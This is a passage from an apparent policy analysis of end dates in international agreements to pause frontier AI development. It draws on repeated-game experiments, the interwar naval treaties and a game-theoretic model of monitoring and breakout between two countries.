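| Random, two rounds expected (*δ* = ½) | 31% | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| Known, two rounds | 13% | 7% | – | – |

When players knew a game would last four rounds, they cooperated in the last round about as rarely as in single-round games, where the rate was 9–10%. They also cooperated less from the start, which suggests that they anticipated the end. In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked players what they expected the other player to do. The answers were generally accurate, and how players expected behaviour to change during a game depended on whether its length was known.

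Dal Bó also tested the threshold. Half his sessions used the payoffs that require a continuation chance of 0.54, and the others used the payoffs that require 0.45. When the actual chance was 0.5, both players cooperated in 3% of rounds in the first group and 19% in the second. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), Dal Bó and Fréchette gave each participant between 23 and 77 games. Cooperation declined to low levels with experience when the continuation chance was below the threshold, and was still hard to establish when it was above. They doubt the common assumption that people will cooperate whenever the theory allows it.

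Normann and Wallace (2011), however, in *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma*, found no significant difference in average cooperation between games with a known end, an unknown end and two kinds of random end. They suggest that people may need to play the whole game several times before backward reasoning affects them. Dal Bó's data fit this explanation. In the first game, players cooperated 40% of the time with the random ending of four expected rounds and 32% with the known ending. By the tenth game, the rates were 46% and 21%.

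Governments will not get ten attempts at a halt on frontier AI, so they may resemble the inexperienced players. If they do, an end date would do less damage than the theory predicts. But governments also employ people who know the theory and have themselves watched other agreements expire.

Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied how cooperation breaks down when the end is known. They reanalysed five earlier experiments and ran their own at New York University, with games of four or eight rounds. Mutual cooperation always earned each player 51 points, and mutual defection 39. In the high-temptation games, a player who defected against a cooperator earned 87 points and the cooperator earned 5. In the low-temptation games, the figures were 63 and 22. Most students played 30 games against changing partners, and the table shows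 the second half of these.

| Game | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds, high temptation | 100% | 20% | 3% |
| 8 rounds, high temptation | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| 4 rounds, low temptation | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| 8 rounds, low temptation | 19% | 88% | 3% |

Suppose a player can either cooperate until somebody defects or always defect. The "confidence needed" is how likely the player must think it is that the partner will choose the first strategy, for that strategy to do as well as the second. It predicts first-round cooperation well. The two games that need 41% differ in length, but their first-round cooperation rates were not statistically different. A longer game therefore seems to encourage cooperation because players have more to gain from cooperating, rather than because they find it harder to reason back from a distant end.

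Players learned to cooperate up to some round and defect from then on. With experience they began defecting earlier, but the change was slow. In the eight-round game with low temptation, the round in which cooperation most often broke down came about one round earlier for every ten games played. When Embrey and colleagues simulated 1,000 games of this kind, cooperation was still declining, but the simulated players continued to cooperate in the early rounds.

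If states behaved similarly, a mutual halt with a fixed end would be at risk mainly in its last years, and a longer term would make the early years safer. The speed of response may matter even more than the end date. In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) let pairs play for 60 seconds and change their choices at any moment. In most versions, the median pair cooperated about 90% of the time, despite the fixed length. When they divided the game into eight separate rounds, pairs cooperated less than half as often. A player who can respond at once leaves a defector almost no time to profit. For AI, this suggests that detecting forbidden training runs quickly could offset some of the harm from a known end date while the limits are in force.

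These results are better evidence for the direction of the effects than for their size. The students could see exactly what their partners had done, and the stakes were small. In one of Dal Bó's games, defecting against a defector earned an extra 12.5 cents. Governments can negotiate and impose other penalties, which should help cooperation, but they can also cheat unnoticed.

### When AGI may arrive before the end date

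An AI agreement has two possible end points, the known date when its term expires and the unknown date when AGI arrives. A random ending helps sustain cooperation because there is always some chance of another round. A ten-year agreement that nobody expects to renew offers no such chance after year 10, even if the arrival date of AGI is unknown. With no year 11 to protect, cooperation can still unravel from year 10. The possibility of AGI adds a chance that the agreement will lose its value sooner, which gives each party less to lose by cheating now.

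Even an agreement without an end date could fail for this reason. If the median arrival date is one year away, the chance of getting through the next year without AGI is 50%, below the threshold of 0.54 in the example. If a halt reduced progress to half its normal speed, the median would be two years away and the chance would be 71%, above the threshold. The more a halt slows progress, the more reason the parties have to keep it.

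The real threshold could be much higher than in the student games. If the reward for defecting alone were 300 points instead of 100, the threshold would be 0.89. Even a median of four years, which gives an 84% chance of getting through each year, would then be too short. Finke adds that reputation may be the main restraint on a great power unless the parties can shut down each other's AI infrastructure. Reputation is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI continue to trade, which is uncertain. A state that expects AGI to make it self-sufficient would have little reason to protect its reputation.

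A state that renounces frontier AI alone and waits for its promise to end is betting that AGI will not arrive elsewhere first. Suppose its promise lasts ten years and it then needs three more to catch up. Its plan works only if AGI has not arrived by year 13. The chance of that is 69% if the median arrival date is 24 years away, but 11% if it is four years away.

Waiting therefore suits states that expect AGI late. They also give up the least by signing, so a long one-sided promise may attract the governments most content to wait. A government that expects AGI soon would more likely refuse to sign, or sign and later withdraw or attempt a breakout before the term ends.

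Waiting is much safer in a mutual halt because the likely winners of the race have also stopped. If the median arrival date for AGI is four years away at full speed, the chance that AGI has not arrived after five years rises from 42% to 65% when everyone slows to half speed.

The halt can also leave less work to do before AGI when the end date arrives. In the earlier example of a five-year halt at half speed, only 18 months of work remain when the limits lapse, so a six-month head start would be a third of that work. The United States might lose its lead of around seven months if its companies needed a year to reassemble their teams and China's needed three months. A trailing power therefore has a particular reason to wait, and the leader has a reason to oppose a halt that ends this way. Both also have a reason to begin racing slightly before the end date, which is how unravelling would start.

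### Whether waiting is a problem

Waiting is arguably just compliance. If a state promises ten years of restraint and keeps that promise, the other parties get what they agreed to, even if the state always meant to resume development. During those years its interests may change, a new government may take over, or everyone may learn that AGI is less valuable or more dangerous than they thought.

The reply holds if the parties needed the delay itself. The same five-year halt delays AGI by two and a half years even if every party waits impatiently and starts racing the day the limits lapse. If that gives safety researchers enough time, the parties' motives matter little. A one-sided promise likewise gives the other parties what they needed if they mainly wanted to keep one more competitor out of the race during a dangerous period.

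The case for an end date is weaker if the parties wanted to prevent a state from ever developing AGI, or to hold back until AI was safe. Scher and colleagues want to hold back until AI is safe, so they can't count a halt as a success merely because everyone obeyed it until it expired.

The hope that governments will change their minds also deserves some scepticism. Between January 2027 and January 2037, American voters will choose a president three times, and any of the winners could be more eager to race than the one who signed. A new government is most likely to help the other parties if they already expected the state to resume development. If they expected it to renew the agreement, they have more to lose from the change than to gain. Events could also sway a state either way, since one that sees AI enrich its rivals will want to resume more than it did at the signing, while one that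 sees AI cause disasters may want to stay out.

The effect of an agreement on a state should be judged against what the state would have done without one. If it would have developed frontier AI immediately, the agreement delays it by the length of the term, even if it plans to resume on the first permitted day. If it could not have afforded to do so, and the benefits it received for its restraint paid for a programme after the term ended, the other parties may have gained a few years of restraint but helped create a competitor they would not otherwise have faced.

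Waiting is also less harmful if the state would need years to catch up after the end date, because the other parties could use that time to negotiate or prepare. They lose that time if the state spends the agreement's term reducing the work it will have to do later.

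## Preparing a breakout as restrictions end

A state that intends to resume frontier AI development can do some of the work before its promise expires. It can prepare lawfully, for example by building data centres for uses that the agreement permits. If the limits end on different dates, it can expand openly each time one lapses. It can also break the agreement by training forbidden systems in secret. Each of these affects the response window left when the last limit ends. After that, the other parties can't punish the state for resuming, so they would use the window to negotiate or restart their own programmes.

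Suppose a state that has prepared nothing needs 15 months to produce a frontier model, 12 to build a large data centre and three to train the model. If it starts when the restrictions end, the other parties have 15 months to respond. If it lawfully builds the data centre in the last year of the agreement, they have three months after the restrictions end. They would have 15 months' warning if they saw the construction and guessed its purpose, but a data centre for running existing models looks much like one for training new ones.

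Open expansion also leaves the other parties three months to respond if the limit on data centres lapses a year before the limit on training. But all parties will have known since signing when construction could begin, and in a mutual halt the others may build too. Iran's plan to install better centrifuges as its limits lapsed was this kind of expansion. A secret training run that finishes on the end date leaves the other parties no time to respond, and they may first learn of the model when the state uses it.

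### The naval treaties between the wars

The best historical test is a pair of naval treaties that held back battleship building for nearly 15 years and then ended on a known day. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the first, the Washington Naval Treaty, on 6 February 1922. Under the terms printed in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the United States and the British Empire could each replace their battleships up to a total of 525,000 tons. The limit was 315,000 tons for Japan and 175,000 tons each for France and Italy. No new battleship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns above 16 inches, and with a few exceptions the signatories could not start building one for ten years.

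The limits would last until 31 December 1936 and then continue unless one of the five parties had given two years' notice, so the end date was not quite a sunset clause. A single notice would end the treaty for all five and oblige them to meet within a year. The London Naval Treaty of 1930, which extended the pause in battleship building by five years, had a sunset clause. Most of its provisions would lapse on 31 December 1936, according to the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, and the parties would meet in 1935 to draft a successor.

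Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the Washington naval limits in 1936. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that Japan wanted to abolish the fixed ratio between the fleets and had "no intention whatever to proceed to naval aggrandisement". Japan's navy was already planning the Yamato class, the largest battleships ever built.

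| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1934 | Work begins on 46 cm (18.1-inch) guns and their mountings |
| October 1934 | The Naval General Staff orders a design with at least eight such guns |
| 29 December 1934 | Japan gives notice |
| 20 July 1936 | Designers finish the last preliminary study |
| 31 December 1936 | The Washington and London limits end |
| March 1937 | The navy settles the final design and orders the *Yamato* |
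| 4 November 1937 | Construction of the *Yamato* begins |
| 16 December 1941 | The *Yamato* enters service |

The April and October 1934 dates come from Warship Projects' *Yamato class genesis* (2018), a detailed history on an enthusiast's site. Other accounts place the first studies after the notice. NavWeaps, a reference site on naval guns, dates discussions of the gun's length to 1934–35, which fits either version. In both versions, the navy did most of its design work while the limits were in force.

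This work was lawful because the treaty banned building or acquiring such ships but not designing them. The navy still hid it. From the start, it called the guns "special type 40 cm", which was about the permitted size, and NavWeaps reports that American photo interpreters first identified them as 18-inch guns in February 1944. An agreement that punishes only violations therefore does not address preparation that is permitted but secret.

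The early start saved the navy a good deal of time. By Warship Projects' dates, construction began 43 months after the first work on the guns, and 33 of those months fell before the limits ended. If the navy had waited until January 1937 and then worked at the same pace, it would have started building in the summer of 1940. It would probably have hurried, so the saving may have been smaller.

The navy also used permitted ships to test ideas for the forbidden ones. According to Warship Projects, it used its heavy cruisers to test gun turret arrangements and launched a submarine tender, the *Taigei*, partly to try out large diesel engines. The engines gave about half the power the engineers had hoped for, and the navy later dropped diesels from the *Yamato*. It designed its Mogami-class cruisers so that it could replace their 6-inch guns with 8-inch ones, which it began doing in 1939. Routine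 building also kept the workforce in practice. The U.S. Naval Institute (1951) observed that Japanese shipyards "did not sleep between wars, as ours did".

### What the other navies did

Italy, which never gave notice, is the clearest case of a breach before expiry. The treaty allowed it to start new battleships from 1927, and in 1934 it began building the Littorio class. The finished ships displaced about 40,000 tons, about 5,000 over the limit. Each government reported the tonnage of its own ships, and the treaty did not provide for inspections.

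The United States was slower to use the two years' notice. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), Hull expressed regret but accepted that "any nation has the right not to renew a treaty". Time wrote that week that the world had long expected the news. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2012), the United States "reacted sluggishly". A later article from the U.S. Naval Institute attributes the calm to American and British leaders' confidence that they would win any arms race.

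That confidence was largely justified. The battleship *Washington*, begun seven months after the *Yamato*, entered service seven months before it. American yards needed 35 months to build a ship of 35,000 tons, while the *Yamato*, at 64,000 tons, took 49. Fujimoto Kikuo, who headed Japanese warship design until the mid-1930s, had planned on a ten-year lead in the size of guns. Battleships, whose limits Japan had prepared thoroughly to exceed, were also losing their importance. Aircraft sank both giant battleships that Japan completed, and the *Yamato* fired on enemy ships only once.

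The other powers also tried to keep some limits in place. Japan withdrew from the conference meant to produce a successor treaty and then refused to agree to a limit on gun size, according to the headings in the Office of the Historian's *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States, Japan, 1931–1941*. The 1936 treaty was to run until the end of 1942. Under the text at the National Library of New Zealand, members had to tell each other the details of a new ship before starting to build it. This exchange of information did not cover Japan, whose plans mattered most, because Japan had not joined.

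### Whether the end date caused the build-up

The treaty's end date clearly determined when Japan began construction. Japan gave notice almost as late as it could while still being able to leave in 1936, and it started no battleship above the limit until the treaty had expired. It is harder to show that the date gave Japan a reason to build.

Japanese naval officers had opposed the limits since the 1920s. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* argues that the navy's leaders wanted an arms race and intended the Yamato class as a way out of the treaty system. Hiraga Yuzuru, another leading designer, had sketched a ship of about 62,000 tons with nine 45 cm guns in September 1929, more than seven years before the limits ended. Japan had also invaded Manchuria in 1931 and then left the League of Nations. *Institutional Dynamics, Civil-Military Relations and Japan's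 1936 Withdrawal from the Washington System* (Fatton, 2017) traces the withdrawal to the navy's 1934 demand for a drastic revision of the limits, which the civilian government accepted. The Washington limits would have continued if Japan had not given notice to end them.

The expiry date did contribute in one respect, by freeing every navy to build on the same day, when the old fleets were overdue for replacement. The 1922 treaty had allowed the United States and Britain each to start one or two replacement battleships a year from 1931, for a total of ten each by the end of 1936, but the London treaty postponed these ships. Even friendly powers would have ordered many battleships in 1937. Bywater reported in *Japanese Navy* that Japan's new programme was its largest since 1920–21, but some of that increase would have come under any government.

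On balance, the end date mostly determined when the build-up happened and made it more abrupt, though a larger effect can't be ruled out. A Japanese government that had just accepted the London limits might have renewed them if the parties had first been able to leave in 1931. But Japan might have withdrawn even if the parties had been bound until 1946, as it did from the League of Nations.

Finke would omit a withdrawal clause from an AI agreement if every state able to build frontier AI had joined, citing the relative success of the Washington treaty. Unlike most arms-control treaties, that treaty gave no party a right to leave before the end date, although a party at war could suspend most of its obligations. Japan stayed for the full term, which partly supports Finke's argument. But a battleship took years to build, so Japan lost little by waiting until it could legally leave.

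### What a state could stockpile for AI

If an agreement banned only large training runs, a state could lawfully accumulate almost everything needed for one. It could buy chips to run existing models, house them in data centres and connect these to new power stations. It could employ researchers to work on models below the ceiling, which would keep them in practice, much as building small warships kept Japan's shipyards in practice. The researchers could also develop better training methods without publishing them.

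Many governments could afford the chips. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 Nvidia H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so 100,000 would cost roughly $3 billion. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run used 40% of that capacity, 10,000 chips would reach the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, and 100,000 would reach a hundred times the ceiling in about a month. A state with chips already in place could far exceed the ceiling, though not necessarily build AGI, before other governments had agreed on a response.

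Data centres are also much faster to build than battleships. Finke, using figures from Epoch AI, puts the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale site at 12 months, and the shortest achieved so far for any frontier data centre at about four months. Even a state that had prepared nothing could therefore be ready to train within a year, whereas the *Yamato* entered service almost five years after the limits ended. The time could fall if the smallest site that matters becomes easier to build.

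Chips age, so a state planning to resume frontier AI development in year 11 has little reason to buy them in year 2. Purchases would probably cluster in the last two or three years of the term, which would give the other parties some warning. Power stations and buildings last much longer, and a government can truthfully say it needs them for something else.

Unpublished algorithms are the hardest to detect. They take up no space and can accumulate throughout the term. The Yamato designs were similarly easy to keep secret, but they could not multiply a shipyard's output the way better algorithms multiply what each chip can do. A method that cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third would shorten a three-month training run to one month on the same hardware. An inspector who had counted every chip correctly would still overestimate the response window by two months.

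### Limiting the inputs

If developers who expect no renewal will spend the last years preparing, as Finke argues, one remedy is to extend the limits to the preparations. The naval powers tried this on a small scale. They agreed not to prepare merchant ships in peacetime for conversion into warships, except by stiffening decks for guns of up to 6 inches. They also froze fortifications, naval bases and repair facilities across much of the Pacific. But they did not limit design work or shipyards, and the rule on merchant ships did not cover naval auxiliaries such as the *Taigei*, which later became an aircraft carrier.

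Scher and colleagues would go much further. Governments would locate existing AI chips, track new ones from the factory and allow no more than 16 H100s or their equivalent outside monitored facilities. Inspectors at those facilities would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones, and would at first have continuous physical access. Together with the limits on research, these rules cover every important input except electricity.

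Limits on hardware would also lengthen the response window most, provided that they stayed in force until the limits on training ended. A state that cannot assemble the chips in advance has to start by buying and installing them. If every limit lapses on the same day, however, the state gains the right to build and to train at once, and the other parties have only the construction time in which to respond. Letting the limits on hardware lapse *after* those on training would make no sense for a developer that wants to resume, but it would give the other parties longer.

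### Ending the limits gradually

The parties could instead raise the ceiling in steps, for example tenfold each year for three years, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. After the first increase, a state that had prepared for a 10²⁷ FLOP run could train only up to 10²⁵ FLOP, and would have to wait two more years to use all of its capacity. The other parties would have time to see what the larger models can do and to respond.

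The 1922 timetable, which allowed one or two battleships a year, was a gradual release of this kind. In 1930 the naval powers postponed it without spreading out the backlog, which turned a slow return to building into a sudden one. Parties that extend an AI halt could make the same mistake if they postpone only the early steps and keep the old final date for every limit.

Gradual expiry has drawbacks too. Either inspections must continue for three years after a ten-year term, or the restrictions must start loosening in year 7, when the parties had wanted full restraint. Everyone can also prepare for each step, as they could for a single end date. And because nobody knows what scale of training is dangerous, a single step might be enough to go from safe training to dangerous training.

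### Inspections that outlast the limits

Inspectors could stay after the limits expire, as they were due to in Iran for centrifuge parts and uranium ore. They would tell the other parties when a large training run had begun, though they would not slow anyone down. If the run takes three months and the others would otherwise discover it after two, continued inspection gives them three months to respond instead of one.

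A government may refuse inspectors once the restrictions end. Japan's navy argued in 1936 that publishing its future plans would harm national defence and draw the country into a naval competition, according to a telegram published by the Office of the Historian. The parties would therefore have to agree on the duty to admit inspectors when they sign, and have it end later than the restrictions. They would also be accepting the risk that verification leaks sensitive information, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge in their proposal.

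### Extending the term after a violation

Under a clause reported from the 2026 talks with Iran, a violation would lengthen the halt. This would make secret work before expiry less attractive, but the naval record suggests that it would catch little of the preparation for a breakout. Japan's design work broke no rules, and although Italy's ships did, no other party could easily have proved it before the limits ended because there were no inspectors to measure them. In a mutual halt, the parties would also have to decide whom the extension binds. Binding only the violator would give that state a strong reason to leave the agreement, while binding everyone would give any party that prefers a longer halt a reason to make accusations. The clause works best alongside intrusive inspection.

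### The cost to ordinary computing

Limits on inputs also restrict people who have no interest in frontier AI. A university group that owns 20 H100s to simulate proteins would exceed the proposed cap and have to move its machines to a monitored facility or give some up. Hospitals, banks and cloud companies use the same buildings and power lines as AI developers, and increasingly the same chips. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets, though they intend people to keep using today's AI. They hope tamper-resistant controls built into the chips will eventually allow more uses with fewer inspections, but those controls still have to be developed.

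The objection is strongest against a one-sided promise. A strict ban on preparation would remove much of the access to AI infrastructure offered to persuade the state to sign. Its hospitals and universities could use data centres abroad, but the state would then depend on foreign governments for an ordinary commercial service and might reasonably ask for more in return.

A narrower rule would follow the naval powers' treatment of merchant ships, which could trade freely but could not carry the fittings of a warship. For AI, the parties might leave small clusters alone and restrict the fast connections that let thousands of chips work on a single training run. Many civilian users could do without these connections, but anyone running the largest models needs them. Engineers under a ban would also look for ways to train over slower ones. Still, the rule would place most of the burden on the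 few operators who could break out, and it would not affect the university group with its 20 chips.

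## How growing computing power limits the length of a pause

The response window can shrink even if nobody cheats or prepares to. During a mutual halt, companies may go on installing chips to run existing models, so a secret programme that starts in year 3 would have far more compute than one that starts in year 1. The main finding of the economist Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026) is that, because of this growth, two countries may be willing to keep a pause for a year or two and then lose their reason to, although neither has broken it. Gan presents this as a test for any long pause, including the five-year one in the AI Futures Project's Plan A scenario.

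### A leader and a follower six months behind

The model has two countries, a leader and a follower six months behind it. They pause when the leader reaches the Automated Coder milestone and plan to resume 36 months later. During the pause, both stop trying to make AI more capable but continue safety research. Compute doubles every six months throughout. Gan assumes that four times the compute only doubles the pace of research, so each country's research capacity doubles once a year.

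If the follower secretly breaks the pause, it advances through its own research and through diffusion, which means picking up ideas and methods from the leader. Diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. It closes a constant 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower gets closer. This is why a follower six months behind would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The six-month and 12-month figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months and the catch-up time at about a year.

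If the follower starts catching up later in the pause, it has more research capacity, but the gap and the rate of diffusion stay the same. Gan's values imply that the follower's own research would close 2.4% of the original gap per month at the start of the pause and 9.7% after two years, when its research capacity has quadrupled. The catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.61 after one year and 5.74 after two. Comparing the two countries' best models would not reveal this change.

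Inspectors would therefore have to find secret programmes faster as the pause went on. If they typically needed ten months, they would be in time at the start of the pause, but a year later the follower would overtake the leader before they found the programme.

### What it takes to deter a secret programme

Gan then asks whether the two governments would want to keep the agreement. Each values survival at 1 and full control over the outcome at 4, and expects half of that control if both pause or both race. Developing AI lowers a government's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe that destroys everything of value is 10% if neither country advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do.

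| What a country does | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Pauses, and so does its rival | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Breaks out while its rival waits | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Races against its rival | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so without inspections both countries advance and end up with 1.0 instead of 2.5.

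Inspections make breaking out less attractive because a country that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. It would do so because racing gives it 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The country that broke out would then also get 1.0 instead of 3.2. If inspectors have a chance *p* of finding the programme in time, the average payoff from breaking out is 3.2(1 − *p*) + 1.0*p*. Once *p* reaches 32%, this is no better than the 2.5 from complying.

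The chance of finding a secret programme in time depends on how intensively inspectors monitor and how long the response window is. If inspectors would make an average of *m* findings per month when a secret programme exists, and the window is *w* months, the chance of at least one finding is 1 − e^(−*mw*). This reaches 32% when *mw* is 0.383. The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, so a 32% chance requires an *m* of 0.0319, or an average of one finding every 31 months. If the window halves, *m* must double to keep the same chance.

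Each unit of monitoring, *m*, lowers the value each country gets from the pause by 27 units. Compared with racing, the pause is worth an extra 1.5 to each, so neither will accept an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556. The shortest window in which that much monitoring still deters a breakout, which Gan calls the critical window, is 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of the pause after paying for it |
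|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. Until then, some level of monitoring is both strong enough to deter a breakout and cheap enough for both governments to accept. By month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but the pause would be worth 0.70 after subtracting their cost, compared with 1.0 for racing.

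This deterrence is weak. It makes a breakout unattractive on average, but a government that tried one anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Even if both countries adopted the most monitoring they could accept at the start, a breakout would succeed about half the time. Cutting that to one in ten would take about three and a half times as much monitoring as either would accept. Governments that regard a rival's breakout as a disaster, and not just as a bad bet for the rival, would find the agreement inadequate well before month 18.9.

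### What moves the date

Gan varies the inputs one at a time, and the date moves a long way.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equally good safety research | 25.5 |
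| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |
| Equal countries, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| Equal countries, and a six-month lead is decisive | Never |

Doubling the cost of monitoring raises the critical window to 13.79 months, longer than the 12 months available on the first day. A slow restart also shortens the agreement, because the leader has to begin preparing before the follower catches up. If preparation takes two months, the agreement ends eight months earlier. A government that dismissed its research teams during the pause would need much longer than two months to prepare.

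Safety research can lengthen the pause by making it more valuable. In the main example, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement also requires the follower to match the leader, and inspectors check that it does, the chance of catastrophe after a 36-month pause falls by about a third in Gan's simulations. Applying the same cut to the 10% risk in the game raises the value of mutual restraint from 2.5 to 2.6. This reduces the temptation to break out, makes each side willing to pay more for monitoring, and shortens the critical window to 5.44 months. The agreement could then last until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if checking the safety research raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

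An agreement between similar countries is more fragile. If the follower were still six months behind but had as much compute as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months even at the start, and no agreement could begin. If both countries have the same capability, any secret advance puts the cheater ahead at once, so the question becomes how long it needs to build a lead that matters. Suppose a decisive lead is as much progress as a country makes in its first 12 months at full speed. A programme that starts in month *d* of the pause then needs

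12 × log₂(1 + 2^(−*d*/12)) months.

That is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two. It passes the critical window at month 12.4.

### The chance of catastrophe by length of pause

In Gan's simulations, a longer pause is safer if both countries comply, because safety researchers have more time before development resumes. The size of the benefit depends on what happens when the first country builds AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under "first-arrival closure", the danger in both countries then ends, for example because the first country uses its AI to defend against the other's. Under "independent closure", the other country remains dangerous until it builds such AI too.

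| | First-arrival closure | Independent closure |
|---|---|---|
| Race at full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Leader alone pauses for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | Not given |
| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | Not given |
| Both pause for 48 months | 1.5% | Not given |

These percentages start from the AI Futures Project's illustrative figure of a 75% risk for a single country at full speed, so the comparisons matter more than the levels. If the first arrival ends the danger, two years of pause bring nearly all the benefit, and a third year removes only about five percentage points of risk. If it does not, even two years leave a 79% chance of catastrophe. Gan acknowledges that first-arrival closure is an assumption, not a result of the model. It is a strong assumption because it requires the winner to neutralise a rival's dangerous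 AI without causing a catastrophe.

The benefit of a longer pause also depends on the speed of development. The main simulations assume that getting from Automated Coder to the final milestone takes 18 months at full speed. If it takes 36 months, the risk under first-arrival closure is 26% with a two-year pause and 10% with a three-year pause, so the third year reduces risk much more than it does in the main simulations.

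### What a scheduled end changes

This analysis assumes that enough of the pause remains for a breakout to succeed. If the follower needs six months to catch up and the pause ends in four, the follower cannot overtake the leader before the leader restarts on schedule, even if the leader never detects the breakout. In the 36-month example, this protection begins at month 31.8, when the remaining pause and the catch-up time are both 4.2 months. This is also why halving the cost of monitoring gives that date. The game no longer describes the situation from then on, though the agreement does not fail at that point.

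In the main example, the dangerous period therefore falls in the middle of the pause, from month 18.9 to month 31.8, when the two governments would no longer pay for enough monitoring and a secret programme would still have time to overtake. A pause of no more than 25.8 months would have no such period. The follower needs 6.89 months to overtake at month 18.9, so by the time monitoring became too expensive, too little of the pause would be left. The same calculation gives limits of about 31 months with matched safety research and 19 months for equal countries when a 12-month lead is decisive. Gan doesn't calculate these limits, but mentions an earlier scheduled restart as one way to protect a longer agreement.

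A near end date discourages one kind of cheating because it leaves too little time to profit, which is a reason for an end date that the earlier arguments did not give. A known end date can also make cooperation unravel, and which effect is stronger depends on what a cheater wants. The last months are useless to a government that needs to overtake its rival before the pause ends, but they may be ideal for one that only wants a better position at the restart. With Gan's values, a follower that started three months before the end of the 36-month pause would close about three-quarters of the gap before the leader resumed.

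We cannot tell from the game whether cheating would be worth the risk if the scheduled restart came before a breakout succeeded. The game's payoff of 3.2 for a successful breakout no longer applies in that case, and Gan notes that the payoff table does not assign a payoff to every way an agreement might expire. The claim that a near end date reduces the danger therefore holds for overtaking during the pause, but not for cheating in general.

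Renewing the pause does not restore the lost catch-up time, because compute has kept growing. After 24 months the catch-up time is 5.74 months, so a new term would have to be shorter than that to prevent overtaking by its length alone.

### How quickly development resumes

The unused compute also matters when every country complies. After a 36-month pause, each country has 64 times the compute it started with and eight times the research capacity. The leader then completes the 18 months of remaining work in 3.6 months and finishes in month 39.6, so the three-year pause delays the final milestone by less than 22 months. A one-year pause delays it by about five months, and a two-year pause by about twelve and a half. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that compute left idle under an international agreement could bring a very fast takeoff once the agreement dissolves.

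How far developers would catch up after a pause is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* contrasts two simple views. A paused laboratory might return to where it would have been without the pause, or it might resume at its old rate, so that a year's pause leaves it a full year behind. AI Impacts expects the truth to lie somewhere between these views but does not know where. Gan's model also lies between them. If developers merely resumed at their old rate, a secret programme would gain nothing from starting late, and the catch-up time would not fall during the pause.

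Gan's companion paper on a single laboratory finds that a pause followed by a fast restart can lower the total risk, even if researchers learn nothing during the pause, because the laboratory later passes through the dangerous stages more quickly. This holds only if the pause starts before about month 13 of the takeoff. A later pause raises the risk because the laboratory holds a more dangerous model while it waits. The result also assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of development. If moving twice as fast is more than twice as dangerous, catching up quickly could cancel the benefit.

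### How much weight month 18.9 can bear

*Agreements Have a Clock* is a preprint by a single author, Gan, and critics have had little time to examine it. Its published formulas reproduce its main dates, so the doubts concern the inputs. Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, and describes the dates as conditional boundaries, not estimates of how long a treaty would last.

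The game's most disputable choice is to count a breakout as successful once the follower passes the leader's frozen position. If the follower starts cheating on the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower overtakes, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first because it does research much faster once it restarts. If arriving first is what matters, this breakout achieves nothing decisive. The game's definition fits a world in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because a government can use it to attack its rival's computer systems. That could well be true, but the game does not establish it.

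The game also uses milder risks than the simulations, with a race carrying a 40% chance of catastrophe instead of 80%. With the simulated figures, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather go on waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be credible, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the threat to be credible, and the agreement can then hold until month 10.4. Gan also tries a much lower level of danger, at which a race carries a 28% risk. The threat is then credible from the start, but the pause is worth so little to each side that the agreement lasts three days. In both cases, the agreement ends well before month 18.9.

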